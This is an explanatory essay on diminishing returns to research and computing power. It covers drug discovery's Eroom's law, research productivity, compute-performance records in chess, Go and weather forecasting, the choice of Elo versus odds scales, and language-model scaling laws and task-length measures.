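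A decline over time also differs slightly from a difficulty curve, which depends on how much has already been found rather than how many years have passed. Asteroids get harder to find because astronomers have already found the large ones. If they had stopped looking in 1950, the next asteroid would be as easy to find now as it was then. So a forecaster who expects effort to grow faster than in the past should also expect ease to fall faster.

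### Drug discovery

In drug discovery, researchers' tools improved enormously while the number of new drugs per dollar fell sharply. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards). In a later essay, Scannell notes that the efficiency of the underlying techniques had meanwhile improved at rates similar to Moore's law, and that DNA sequencing had improved even faster. Spending grew about as fast as the number of drugs per dollar fell, so regulators approved a fairly steady number of drugs each year and the total rose roughly linearly.

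*Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov* (2021), a set of notes on the 2012 paper, lists three of the main causes that paper proposes. A new drug has to improve on the existing ones, so every success raises the standard for the next. Regulators now demand more evidence. Companies moved towards screening many molecules against a single biological target, often without understanding the disease well enough to know whether the target mattered.

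Amdahl's law explains part of the disappointment. Suppose that screening and sequencing made up a quarter of the cost of a new drug. Even if they became free, a dollar would buy only a third more drugs, because clinical trials and other costs would stay the same. But a bottleneck can only limit the gain, so the number of drugs per dollar should still have risen slightly since 1950. It fell, so something else must have become much worse.

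Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley proposed an explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). Companies choose which drugs to try in patients by testing many candidates on isolated proteins, cells and animals. These tests are useful only if they predict what will happen in patients. Scannell and Bosley measured how well a test predicts this as a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. In their model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation could outweigh a tenfold, or even a hundredfold, change in the number of candidates a company tests. Many people in the industry would regard such a change as small, or would have no way of detecting it.

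A simpler version of the model shows why. Suppose the true benefits of the candidates follow a normal distribution, and a company tests N of them and takes the highest scorer into clinical trials. A very high score is partly luck. If the correlation is 0.5, a candidate that scores three standard deviations above average should turn out, on average, only 1.5 above average in patients. The expected benefit of the chosen candidate is therefore

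ρ · m(N)

where ρ is the correlation and m(N) is the expected highest score among N candidates. The table gives the result in standard deviations.

| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

A company that tests 1,000 candidates and raises its test's correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 gains slightly more than one that keeps the old test and runs it on ten times as many. A perfect test of 100 candidates (2.51) would beat a test with a correlation of 0.5 on a million (2.43). The number of candidates matters so little because the normal distribution has a thin tail. When throughput grows exponentially, the quality of the best candidate rises only with the square root of time, whereas it rises in direct proportion to the test's correlation.

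The same table can explain a decline. If the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, a company that tests a hundred times as many candidates still ends up with a worse drug (1.75 instead of 1.94). Scannell and Bosley suspect that something like this happened across the industry. When a disease has a test that predicts well, companies tend to find good treatments and then have little reason to keep working on it. Bacteria in a dish, for example, are a fairly good guide to whether an antibiotic will work in a patient. The diseases that remain are increasingly those without good tests, such as Alzheimer's. This account is plausible but hard to check, because it relies on small changes in correlations that nobody measured at the time.

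The decline in new drugs per research dollar stopped around 2010. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) describes a modest recovery and attributes it partly to better information about which biological targets matter in humans. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 50 in 2024. Spending also rose, so the gain per dollar was smaller and reversed only a little of the earlier fall. Many of the newer drugs are for rare diseases, which need smaller trials, so the count probably overstates how much easier it has become to develop a drug for a common disease.

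Better genetic evidence about targets would be especially valuable under Scannell and Bosley's model. A forecast of drug development based on the falling price of sequencing therefore depends on whether cheaper sequencing improves predictions about patients or only adds more candidates.

### Are ideas getting harder to find, or is growth?

The simplest criticism of Bloom and colleagues is that their benchmark is arbitrary. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find if one compares percentage growth with the number of researchers, but asks why anyone should make that comparison. At the conference Alexander attended, Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, answered that each discovery shrinks transistors by some percentage. That answer works well for chips but is less obvious for corn, where a new variety might just as naturally add a few bushels.

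Clancy reports two other objections to the measures. Henry Kressel points out that engineers also improve chips in ways that transistor counts miss, such as energy efficiency. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that most progress comes from new kinds of technology. A study of horse breeding, for example, would find falling returns and miss the invention of the car. Bloom and colleagues partly answer the second objection, because their health data cover antibiotics, chemotherapy and later treatments together, and returns fell there too. They also found that companies, which are free to move into any new technology, needed more and more research for the same percentage growth in sales or market value. Other researchers have found the same in China and Germany. But a company's sales depend on much more than its research, so this evidence is less direct.

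Several recent studies measure ideas separately from economic growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) linked the patents of American companies to census records from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, which matches the pattern Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per dollar of research rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. A company that doubled its research spending tended to get about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 40% more by the mid-2010s.

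Patents also remained a good predictor of growth. When a company's patent stock grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. After about 2002, other factors held companies back. Fort and colleagues suggest one reason may be that companies now gain less from each other's ideas. They also criticise the use of the Jones equation, because economists can make it fit any industry or period by choosing a different β each time.

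Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and their estimates show associations, not causes. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while companies in information, management and professional services came to account for about two-thirds. This shift may reconcile the two sides. Improving a given technology could keep getting harder, as it did for chips, while inventors as a group kept up their output by moving into software and other new fields, much as Guzey and Rischel argue.

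If ideas are still plentiful, something must stop them from raising growth. Asterisk attributes this to markets. The stock market values the average patent less than it used to, and less productive companies have been gaining market share from more productive ones. *The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) gives a different reason. It found that research by American manufacturers has become more effective, but so has research by their rivals, which makes each company's innovations obsolete sooner. Each company then needs more research just to keep its position, even if inventions have not become harder to make.

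Raising living standards requires getting ideas into use as well as discovering them, so the historical relation between research and growth is useful for forecasting living standards whatever its cause. But the cause affects how long the relation will last, because governments can change a market that protects weak companies but can't change the fact that the easy discoveries have already been made.

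Another criticism concerns the ability of the researchers. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, as the share of the workforce in research tripled. The most able people were mostly in research already, so the newcomers lowered the average. Part of the evidence is that researchers who left for other work had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the typical researcher. Earnings are only a proxy for research ability, but the estimated decline is large enough to matter even if the true decline was much smaller.

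This decline should end when the share of people in research stops rising, whereas the rise in difficulty has no such end. Bloom and colleagues' method attributes all of the fall in productivity to difficulty, so it understates long-run growth. After correcting for this, Ekerdt and Wu get a long-run growth rate 1.85 times as high. In a simple version of the Jones model, that adds half a percentage point a year, enough to double incomes relative to the uncorrected forecast every 138 years.

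Crowding could have a similar effect. In a model from *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), researchers must learn what their colleagues have found before adding to it. A larger community advances faster, so each member spends more time catching up and less time discovering. The paper cites a finding by Johan Chu and James Evans that progress per researcher is slower in larger fields, even among equally mature fields. Crowding would reduce output per researcher as a field grows, however many easy discoveries remained. In the Jones equation, crowding corresponds to a low λ rather than a high β, and its effect would stop getting worse once the field stopped growing.

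## What has more computing power bought, and on what scale is the gain linear?

Computing power is easier to measure than research effort, because engineers can count the operations a machine performs, while economists have to decide whose salaries and which studies to include. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such counts of computing power for five fields: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil.

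### Five records

For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. The slope is the gain that came with each tenfold increase in computing power. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

| Field | Data | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 observations, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
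| Go | 104 observations since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Three-day weather forecasts | 22 observations | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 systems | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 33 observations, all from BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and equal rating differences mean equal odds of winning. The chess ratings come from games against people until 2006, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship, since people could no longer compete. The weather figures are errors in forecasts of daily high and low temperatures by NOAA, the US weather agency. The protein score measures how closely a predicted three-dimensional shape matches the one found in the laboratory, and 100 is a perfect match.

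For chess and weather, the slope and the growth rate of computing power together predict a gain close to the actual one. The computing power that chess programs used grew 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years, so the line implies a gain of 34 Elo points a year. The actual average was 38 points. NOAA's computing power grew tenfold about every five and a half years, which makes eight tenfold increases from 1972 to 2017. The line implies that this growth would cut the error in three-day forecasts by 2.7 degrees, and the error fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0. In both cases, exponential growth in the input went with roughly linear progress, as it did for the lock-searching machine.

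BP's result deserves less trust. Thompson and colleagues estimate that with unchanged computers, its success rate in exploratory offshore drilling would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out. At the estimated gain of 43 points per tenfold increase in computing power, BP would have had to more than double its computing power every year to keep its success rate from falling, but the increase was about 70% a year. BP's computing power also rose about 200,000-fold in 21 years, which at the same estimated gain would add 228 points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. Both estimates depend on separating the effect of computing power from the effect of time. Because the two rose almost together, small errors in the data can shift a large amount from one effect to the other. The analysis excludes three other oil companies because their data were too sparse or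 looked wrong.

### What a faster machine does in chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches. If each player always had ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately) would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean a million. A computer ten times as fast could therefore search one move further in the same time. The difficulty curve is again exponential, with search depth as the level.

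Real programs save work by ignoring moves that look bad. If a program seriously considers only three moves at each turn, a tenfold increase in speed buys about two more moves of depth, so 242 Elo points per tenfold increase comes to about 115 points per move. Depth rises linearly when speed grows exponentially because the tree of possible moves multiplies with each turn, but this doesn't explain why every extra move of depth should add the same number of Elo points. That pattern is an observation. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, planned its hardware on the assumption that ten times the speed was worth 200 points.

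Results from Go suggest that deeper search is only part of the explanation. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, so looking one move further takes roughly twice as many tenfold increases in computing power. If deeper search explained all the progress, and each move of depth were worth about the same, each tenfold increase should have added about half as many points in Go as in chess. Instead, Go programs gained slightly more than chess programs. Much of the progress in Go came from better ways of choosing which moves to examine, notably Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006, and later neural networks.

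### What it does in weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, it is the errors that grow exponentially. A forecast starts from a slightly wrong picture of today's atmosphere, and the mistake spreads. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, recalls the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's estimate that errors in the position and strength of large weather systems double about every three days. If the error starts at e₀ and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E, the forecast lasts for

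T = 3 · log₂(E/e₀) days

Halving the starting error adds three days to the forecast, however large the error was. To extend the forecast from one week to two, forecasters would have to cut the starting error to about a fifth of its size, and each further week would require the same proportional cut.

Forecasters mostly use more computing power to make the grid finer, and the gain from that is smaller than this formula suggests. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats each box as uniform. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The European forecasting centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016, which by this rule takes nearly 13,000 times as much. But a finer grid only removes small-scale errors, and these grow faster than large-scale ones, so an error in a single cloud doubles sooner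 than an error in a storm system.

Palmer works through an idealised case in which observations are perfect, forecasts are good for seven days, and errors at each newly resolved scale double twice as fast as at the scale above. The first halving of the boxes adds three and a half days, the next adds one and three-quarters, and so on. The forecast gets ever closer to 14 days and never passes it. If each halving costs eight times as much, then with C times the original computing power the forecast lasts

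14 − 7/C^(1/3) days

Reaching 12 days takes 43 times the original computing power, 13 days takes 343 times, and 13.9 days takes 343,000 times. Exponential growth in computing power brings slower than linear progress here because there is a limit to the number of days that can be reached.

The height of the ceiling is less certain. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would give useful forecasts for about 15 days in the middle latitudes. The 2025 paper used an AI weather model to find starting conditions that extended useful forecasts considerably beyond the accepted limit. The search works by reducing the forecast's error, so it requires data on how the weather turned out, which no forecaster has at the time.

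NOAA's record of temperature forecasts shows no ceiling yet, but the straight line can't continue forever. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept cutting the error by a third of a degree, the 3 degrees left in 2017 would disappear after nine more increases, in the late 2060s at the past rate of growth. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, under which each tenfold increase cuts the error in three-day forecasts by about 8%. Nine more increases would then leave an error of 1.4 degrees. The power law accounts for 92% of the variation and the straight line for 94%. In Go the power law did better than the line (63% against 49%). Their claim that linear progress takes exponentially more computing therefore describes the past well, but a very weak power law fits their data about equally well.

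### Did the computing power cause the gains?

Two quantities that both rise for decades will correlate whether or not one drives the other. A stricter test compares changes instead of levels, to see whether performance jumped when computing power did. In Go, the effect remained clear, with a gain of 209 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power. BP's gain halved to 22 percentage points. The gain in chess fell to 93 Elo points, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero, and changes in computing power accounted for only 3% of the changes in rating. For weather, only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear effect. Thompson and colleagues reply that the test is harsh because it gives programmers no time to learn to use a new machine.

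They base their argument that faster computers help on what engineers do. Before buying a larger computer, NOAA can test whether more computing would improve a forecast by giving an existing machine two hours for a calculation that normally has to finish in one. The agency uses such trials to help get funding. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these machines, which would be strange if faster ones didn't help. The spending argument is weaker for chess after 1997, when programmers turned to cheaper machines.

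This evidence shows that more computing helps, but not how much of the 242 points, or the 6.7, came from computing alone rather than from better programming over the same years. In the regression, everything except computing power accounts for just 12% of the variation in chess ratings. Yet a test that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a modern chess program on a single ordinary processor from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with vastly more hardware. Better programs clearly helped a great deal, but the regression can't properly separate their effect from that of hardware because the two improved together.

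Protein folding has the cleanest test, since the Rosetta@home project ran the same method with different amounts of computing power. Each tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 points out of 100 for the hardest proteins and by 0.6 to 0.8 points for easier ones. (The paper's text gives these gains as 3% to 8%, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.) The line through the five different systems rises by 6.7 points per tenfold increase for the hardest proteins, more than twenty times what Rosetta gained from computing power alone.

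### New methods that left the old line

Most of that difference comes from better methods. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found figures for computing power in only five. Two of the five describe AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, neural networks from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned from examples to predict a protein's shape. The five systems span a 100,000-fold range of computing power, over which the fitted line rises by 33 points. At Rosetta's rate, the same increase would have added about 1.5 points. Someone who extrapolated from a perfect measurement of Rosetta's returns would have concluded that the problem was out of reach shortly before AlphaFold largely solved it.

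Storm forecasting has followed the same pattern. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion and heat of the air, while AI models learn patterns from past weather. An AFP story, eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), reports that DeepMind's model forecasts tropical storms three days ahead as well as earlier models did two days ahead. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes this as about a decade's progress at the previous pace. If computing power for storm forecasts grew as fast as NOAA's did, it increased sixtyfold in a decade. The new model needed no such increase to make its forecasts. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. It also uses a 28-kilometre grid, 100 times coarser than the physics-based models use, even though meteorologists had thought a fine grid was the main way to forecast a storm's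 strength.

Google DeepMind calls it an open question why such a coarse model does so well. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that reverses the old reasoning. A physics-based model with a fine grid includes small, fast disturbances and so also their fast-growing errors. An AI model trained on coarse data, which leave out these disturbances, learns how they usually affect the large-scale weather without taking on their errors.

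Part of their evidence comes from Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model with four versions. The version that advances the weather 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the version that advances one hour at a time for only 2.0 days. More steps also give errors more chances to build up, which could explain part of this. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified artificial atmosphere, where they could control the training data. Models trained on every detail forecast about seven times worse than models trained on large-scale, widely spaced data. Models that took the shortest steps but were trained without the small scales mostly behaved like the second group.

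The old computing power still contributed to AI weather models, which learn from about 40 years of past weather that physics-based models helped to reconstruct. A US National Hurricane Center official told AFP that physics-based models had built the baseline for the AI ones. The official also warned that individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's predicted path from one run to the next, so specialists still decide which models to trust. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that AI models struggle to forecast extremes with no precedent in their training data.

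Thompson and colleagues expected progress to slow in many fields once chips stop getting cheaper, because each further step would then cost ten times as much as the last. AlphaFold and the storm model show that a field can sometimes advance a step without that extra spending. It is too early to tell whether DeepMind's extra day is a one-off gain or the start of a faster trend.

### The same record on the scale of odds

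In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to challenge a growth-rate argument in a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially for decades, but the best programs' Elo ratings had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years. He concluded that exponential improvement in the inputs can bring merely linear improvement in the result, and thought the same might be true of machines that design better machines.

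Readers objected that the straight line came from the choice of scale. Elo is a logarithm. Behind a rating R lies a strength

s = 10^(R/400)

and when two players meet, the odds between them are simply the ratio of their strengths. (A draw counts as half a win.) A player 400 points ahead is ten times as strong in this sense and takes ten points for every one the opponent takes. Suppose a program starts level with some fixed opponent and improves along the chess line, at 242 points per tenfold increase in computing.

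| Elo lead | Odds against the opponent | Share of points | Computing power, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 45 |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% | 2,000 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 91,000 |

Each row takes 45 times as much computing as the one before. The Elo column goes up by equal steps, the odds column is multiplied by ten each time, and the share of points rises quickly and then almost stops. The returns to computing are logarithmic in Elo but follow a power law in odds, since every doubling of the odds takes about three times as much computing. At the average pace of 38 Elo points a year, the odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every three years for six decades, which is exponential progress.

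In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten calls the alternative scale "ExpElo" and agrees that it predicts results exactly as well as Elo does. Whether progress counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale, so he asks which measure is the natural one. He keeps Elo because chess officials chose it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes, such as expert and master, that are each 200 points wide.

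His evidence shows how people like to rank each other. Like Claasen's law, it suggests that equal multiples feel like equal steps. But Elo isn't the right scale for every question. A gambler betting on a program needs the odds, and a spectator who wants to know who will win learns most from the share of points, which hardly changes after the second row. One of Felten's readers went further, saying that chess performance can only be ranked from worse to better, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten called this arguably correct for chess, but answered that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images a program misidentifies.

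Even there, what the measure means depends on how it is used. Going from 2% errors to 1% raises accuracy by one percentage point and doubles the number of images between mistakes. The change in accuracy matters more to someone who has to check every image by hand anyway, while the number of images between mistakes matters more to someone who wants to stop checking.

The philosopher Toby Ord takes up the dispute in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He treats the strength behind Elo as the more fundamental quantity, and says that papers which contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere have caused confusion, because the headline could equally have been that chess programs improve exponentially. He sees no agreed way to decide between the two. The problem is worse for general intelligence, where people don't even agree on what to measure before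 they choose a scale for it. (A similar problem affects the time horizons that researchers use to track AI models.)

### What a change of scale can't alter

Relabelling a scale changes the distances between points but keeps them in the same order, so the date on which a program passes a named threshold stays the same. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in May 2014. That rating becomes about 16 million on the scale of strengths, and a program would pass both numbers in the same game. The computing power needed to get there is also the same on both scales, about 28 million chess positions a second on the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted.

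Whether progress is linear depends on the scale, but a forecast of such a date is right or wrong on any scale. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional without a handicap in 2015 and one of the best players of all time in 2016. Go programs improved by an average of 84 Elo points a year. At that pace they would have gained 8,400 points in a century, and today's human champion is rated 3,800. However, that average includes AlphaGo's own jump, so Hut couldn't have known it.

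Such dates are imprecise even when progress follows a straight line on an agreed scale. Chess programs were typically rated about 180 Elo points above or below the line for their computing power. At 38 points a year, that is nearly five years of progress, even though the line was fitted to the whole record in hindsight.

Changing the scale doesn't remove a ceiling on performance either. Felten pointed out that nobody can play better than perfectly. Suppose a program makes a mistake on 1% of its moves and a game lasts 50 moves. It then plays about half of its games without an error, and draws those against a perfect opponent. Even if it loses all the others, it scores a quarter of the points, so it is rated no more than 200 Elo points below perfect play. The computer scientist Ken Regan used estimates of real error rates to put perfect play at around 3,600. Felten therefore expected ratings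 to flatten within a few years, on either scale. By July 2021 the program Stockfish had reached 3,547, according to Thompson and colleagues, though ratings from different lists aren't strictly comparable.

Some changes of scale turn a finite limit into an infinite one. Ord gives the example of reliability, which engineers often measure by the average time between failures. A system that fails on one task in a hundred gets through about 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails on one in a thousand gets through about 1,000. As the failure rate falls to zero, this number rises to infinity, while the percentage of tasks completed rises only to 100%. A chart of time between failures could therefore rise without limit when a machine was only becoming fully dependable at one kind of task. When a measure appears to explode, it is worth checking what value it would take if the system did the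 task perfectly.

### Is linear progress small?

Linear growth was enough to take chess programs far beyond the best human players, although Felten's phrase "merely linear" suggests a disappointing result. Gaining 38 Elo points a year, programs went from novice level in 1957 to 665 points above Carlsen's peak rating. Against a program that strong, a person of Carlsen's peak strength could expect to score about two points in a hundred games. How soon linear growth reaches an important level depends on its slope and on how far away that level is, and chess programs crossed the whole range of human skill in a few decades.

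Gwern adds that a small edge can have large effects because contests are repeated. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, was rated 3,358, which gave it an expected score of 94% per game against Carlsen at his peak. If each game is counted as a win or a loss, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. A much smaller lead also becomes decisive over enough games. An average year's progress gives a program about 55% of the points against its predecessor from a year earlier. With a 55% chance of winning each game, it would win 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches.

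Advantages can also multiply within one piece of work. Gwern's example is scientific output, which may depend on the product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. Somebody 10% better on each of ten such factors would produce about 2.6 times as much. Investment returns compound over time, so an extra 1% a year comes to 35% more money after 30 years.

His largest example is the brain. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human 86 billion, 113 times as many. Each added neuron probably brought less than the one before, yet humans have changed the planet far more than cats have. The comparison is a good argument that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. It is a poor guide to how large those consequences will be, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as people do.

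A small edge grows in these ways only if the contest repeats under similar conditions and the results don't all depend on the same piece of luck. A general who is slightly better than the enemy but fights a single decisive battle is only slightly more likely to win it. Gains compound only if whoever makes them can reinvest them, as an investor can but a chess program can't. And if every program gains 38 points a year, none gets ahead of its rivals, however far they all get ahead of people.

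Success also has to be worth something outside the contest. When a reader suggested to Felten that unlimited copies of a near-perfect chess player might amount to an explosion, he answered that people could already make such copies but had little reason to, because more perfect chess would hardly change human life. Weather forecasting has no opponent, so a forecast that is a third of a degree more accurate never gives anyone a 99.9% chance of victory. But power companies, farmers and people in the path of a storm all benefit from forecasts, which are worth an estimated $31.5 billion a year to the United States.

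## Is progress in AI models linear or exponential?

People disagree about which scale to use for AI models, as they do for chess programs, but AI models can be measured in many more ways. Between 2019 and 2025, the best language models' prediction errors shrank slowly, their scores on individual tests rose and then levelled off near 100%, and the length of the software tasks they could do doubled about every seven months.

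### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text. It gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts it so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Researchers call its prediction error the loss. This is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the right token. In OpenAI's 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a smooth but very small power of the computing power used in training, or compute for short:

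loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Toby Ord restates this in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) by defining accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. The compute needed then rises as the 20th power of accuracy, so D(x) = x²⁰, and doubling accuracy takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. In Kaplan's data, the loss fell from 6 to 3 while compute grew a millionfold.

Because this is a power law, exponentially growing compute brings exponential progress, but with a doubling time 20 times longer. If compute quadruples every year, accuracy doubles every ten years. The same gain looks larger when measured in probabilities. Cutting the loss from 6 to 3 raises the probability the model typically gives the right token from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 20.

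DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found returns to compute slightly worse than a power law. One reason is that the loss has a floor above zero, because a writer could often have continued in several ways and nobody can predict text perfectly. The study's formula includes this floor, and the part of the loss above it falls roughly as a power of compute.

### Poor returns and growing budgets

Ord argues that scaling brings poor returns and that fast-growing budgets have made up for this. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By Kaplan's law, each step lowers the loss by only 19%. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, was tested on a mathematics contest for school students, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. When steady gains require exponentially more resources, computer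 scientists usually take this as a sign that the method is close to brute force. Ord admires the logistics of quadrupling data centres every year, but says that most people should count this growth as a cost of progress, not a benefit.

Ord is right that the returns are poor when measured by loss, but how bad they look depends on that choice of scale. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, although its loss was only 19% lower. Ord accepts this and suggests that real-world value may rise much faster than the technical measures do. A system that could replace more than half of human labour would be worth far more than even an enormous training run would cost. Ord thinks Kaplan's law impressed people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei because companies could still afford to multiply their spending thousands of times. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, companies can keep scaling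 up despite these poor returns until they run out of power, chips or training data.

Humans learn from far less text than language models do, which shows that more efficient methods are possible. Anyone who found one could immediately run it on the data centres that companies built for the inefficient method. A forecast based on existing scaling laws would miss the resulting jump in capability, much as a forecast based on Rosetta's returns would have missed AlphaFold.

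### How fast is effective compute growing?

Better methods let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a third each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year.

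Ord objects that better algorithms only shrink the constant in front of a steep curve. This is true of any single improvement, but continued improvements raise the growth rate of effective compute. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, accuracy on Ord's scale would double every 5.6 years instead of every ten.

The estimate of algorithmic progress is disputed, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three well-known figures that seem to agree. Epoch found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed a fourfold gain a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold gain a year, but in the cost of running a model rather than training it. The essay attributes most of this gain to small models learning from the outputs of large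 models that keep improving.

The essay's main objection to Epoch's figure is that some improvements save more compute the larger the model is. Suppose the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cuts the compute needed by some factor relative to its predecessor at the scale of 2018, and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. If companies adopted it in 2018 and afterwards changed only the size of their models, Epoch's method would still record a further tenfold gain from algorithms, or nearly 40% a year. Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, can at first use only 40% of their capacity instead of the usual 60%, and then fixes the problem, it might record a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, even though the growth in its stock of chips already includes that gain.

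The essay estimates that the core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or around 30% a year, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction of how to balance a model's size against its data. Its author acknowledges never having trained a language model, and the estimate leaves out better data, which may matter more. Nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, provides a rough check. It trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73, while the original cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. The essay guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning methods (5-fold), better use of the hardware (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Without cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or a little less than doubling every year.

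The dispute matters most for what would happen if budgets stopped growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, projects that this will happen around 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars. If algorithms triple efficiency every year regardless of budget, effective compute would keep growing threefold a year and would double 44% as often as before. If only a 30% yearly gain is independent of budget, effective compute would double 16% as often as before.

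Progress in algorithms may also have sped up since most of these estimates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, and infers that its algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If compute and algorithms each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept its old pace, only a tripling of the algorithmic part could double the total. (Part of the cause is AI that does AI research, which behaves differently from an input that grows by itself.)

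### The length of tasks

Testing Ord's suggestion that value may rise faster than accuracy requires a measure closer to useful work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced one, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a human.

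METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

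P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, b is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which P is one half. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and the model is usually several times faster than a person. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knows the project would need less time.

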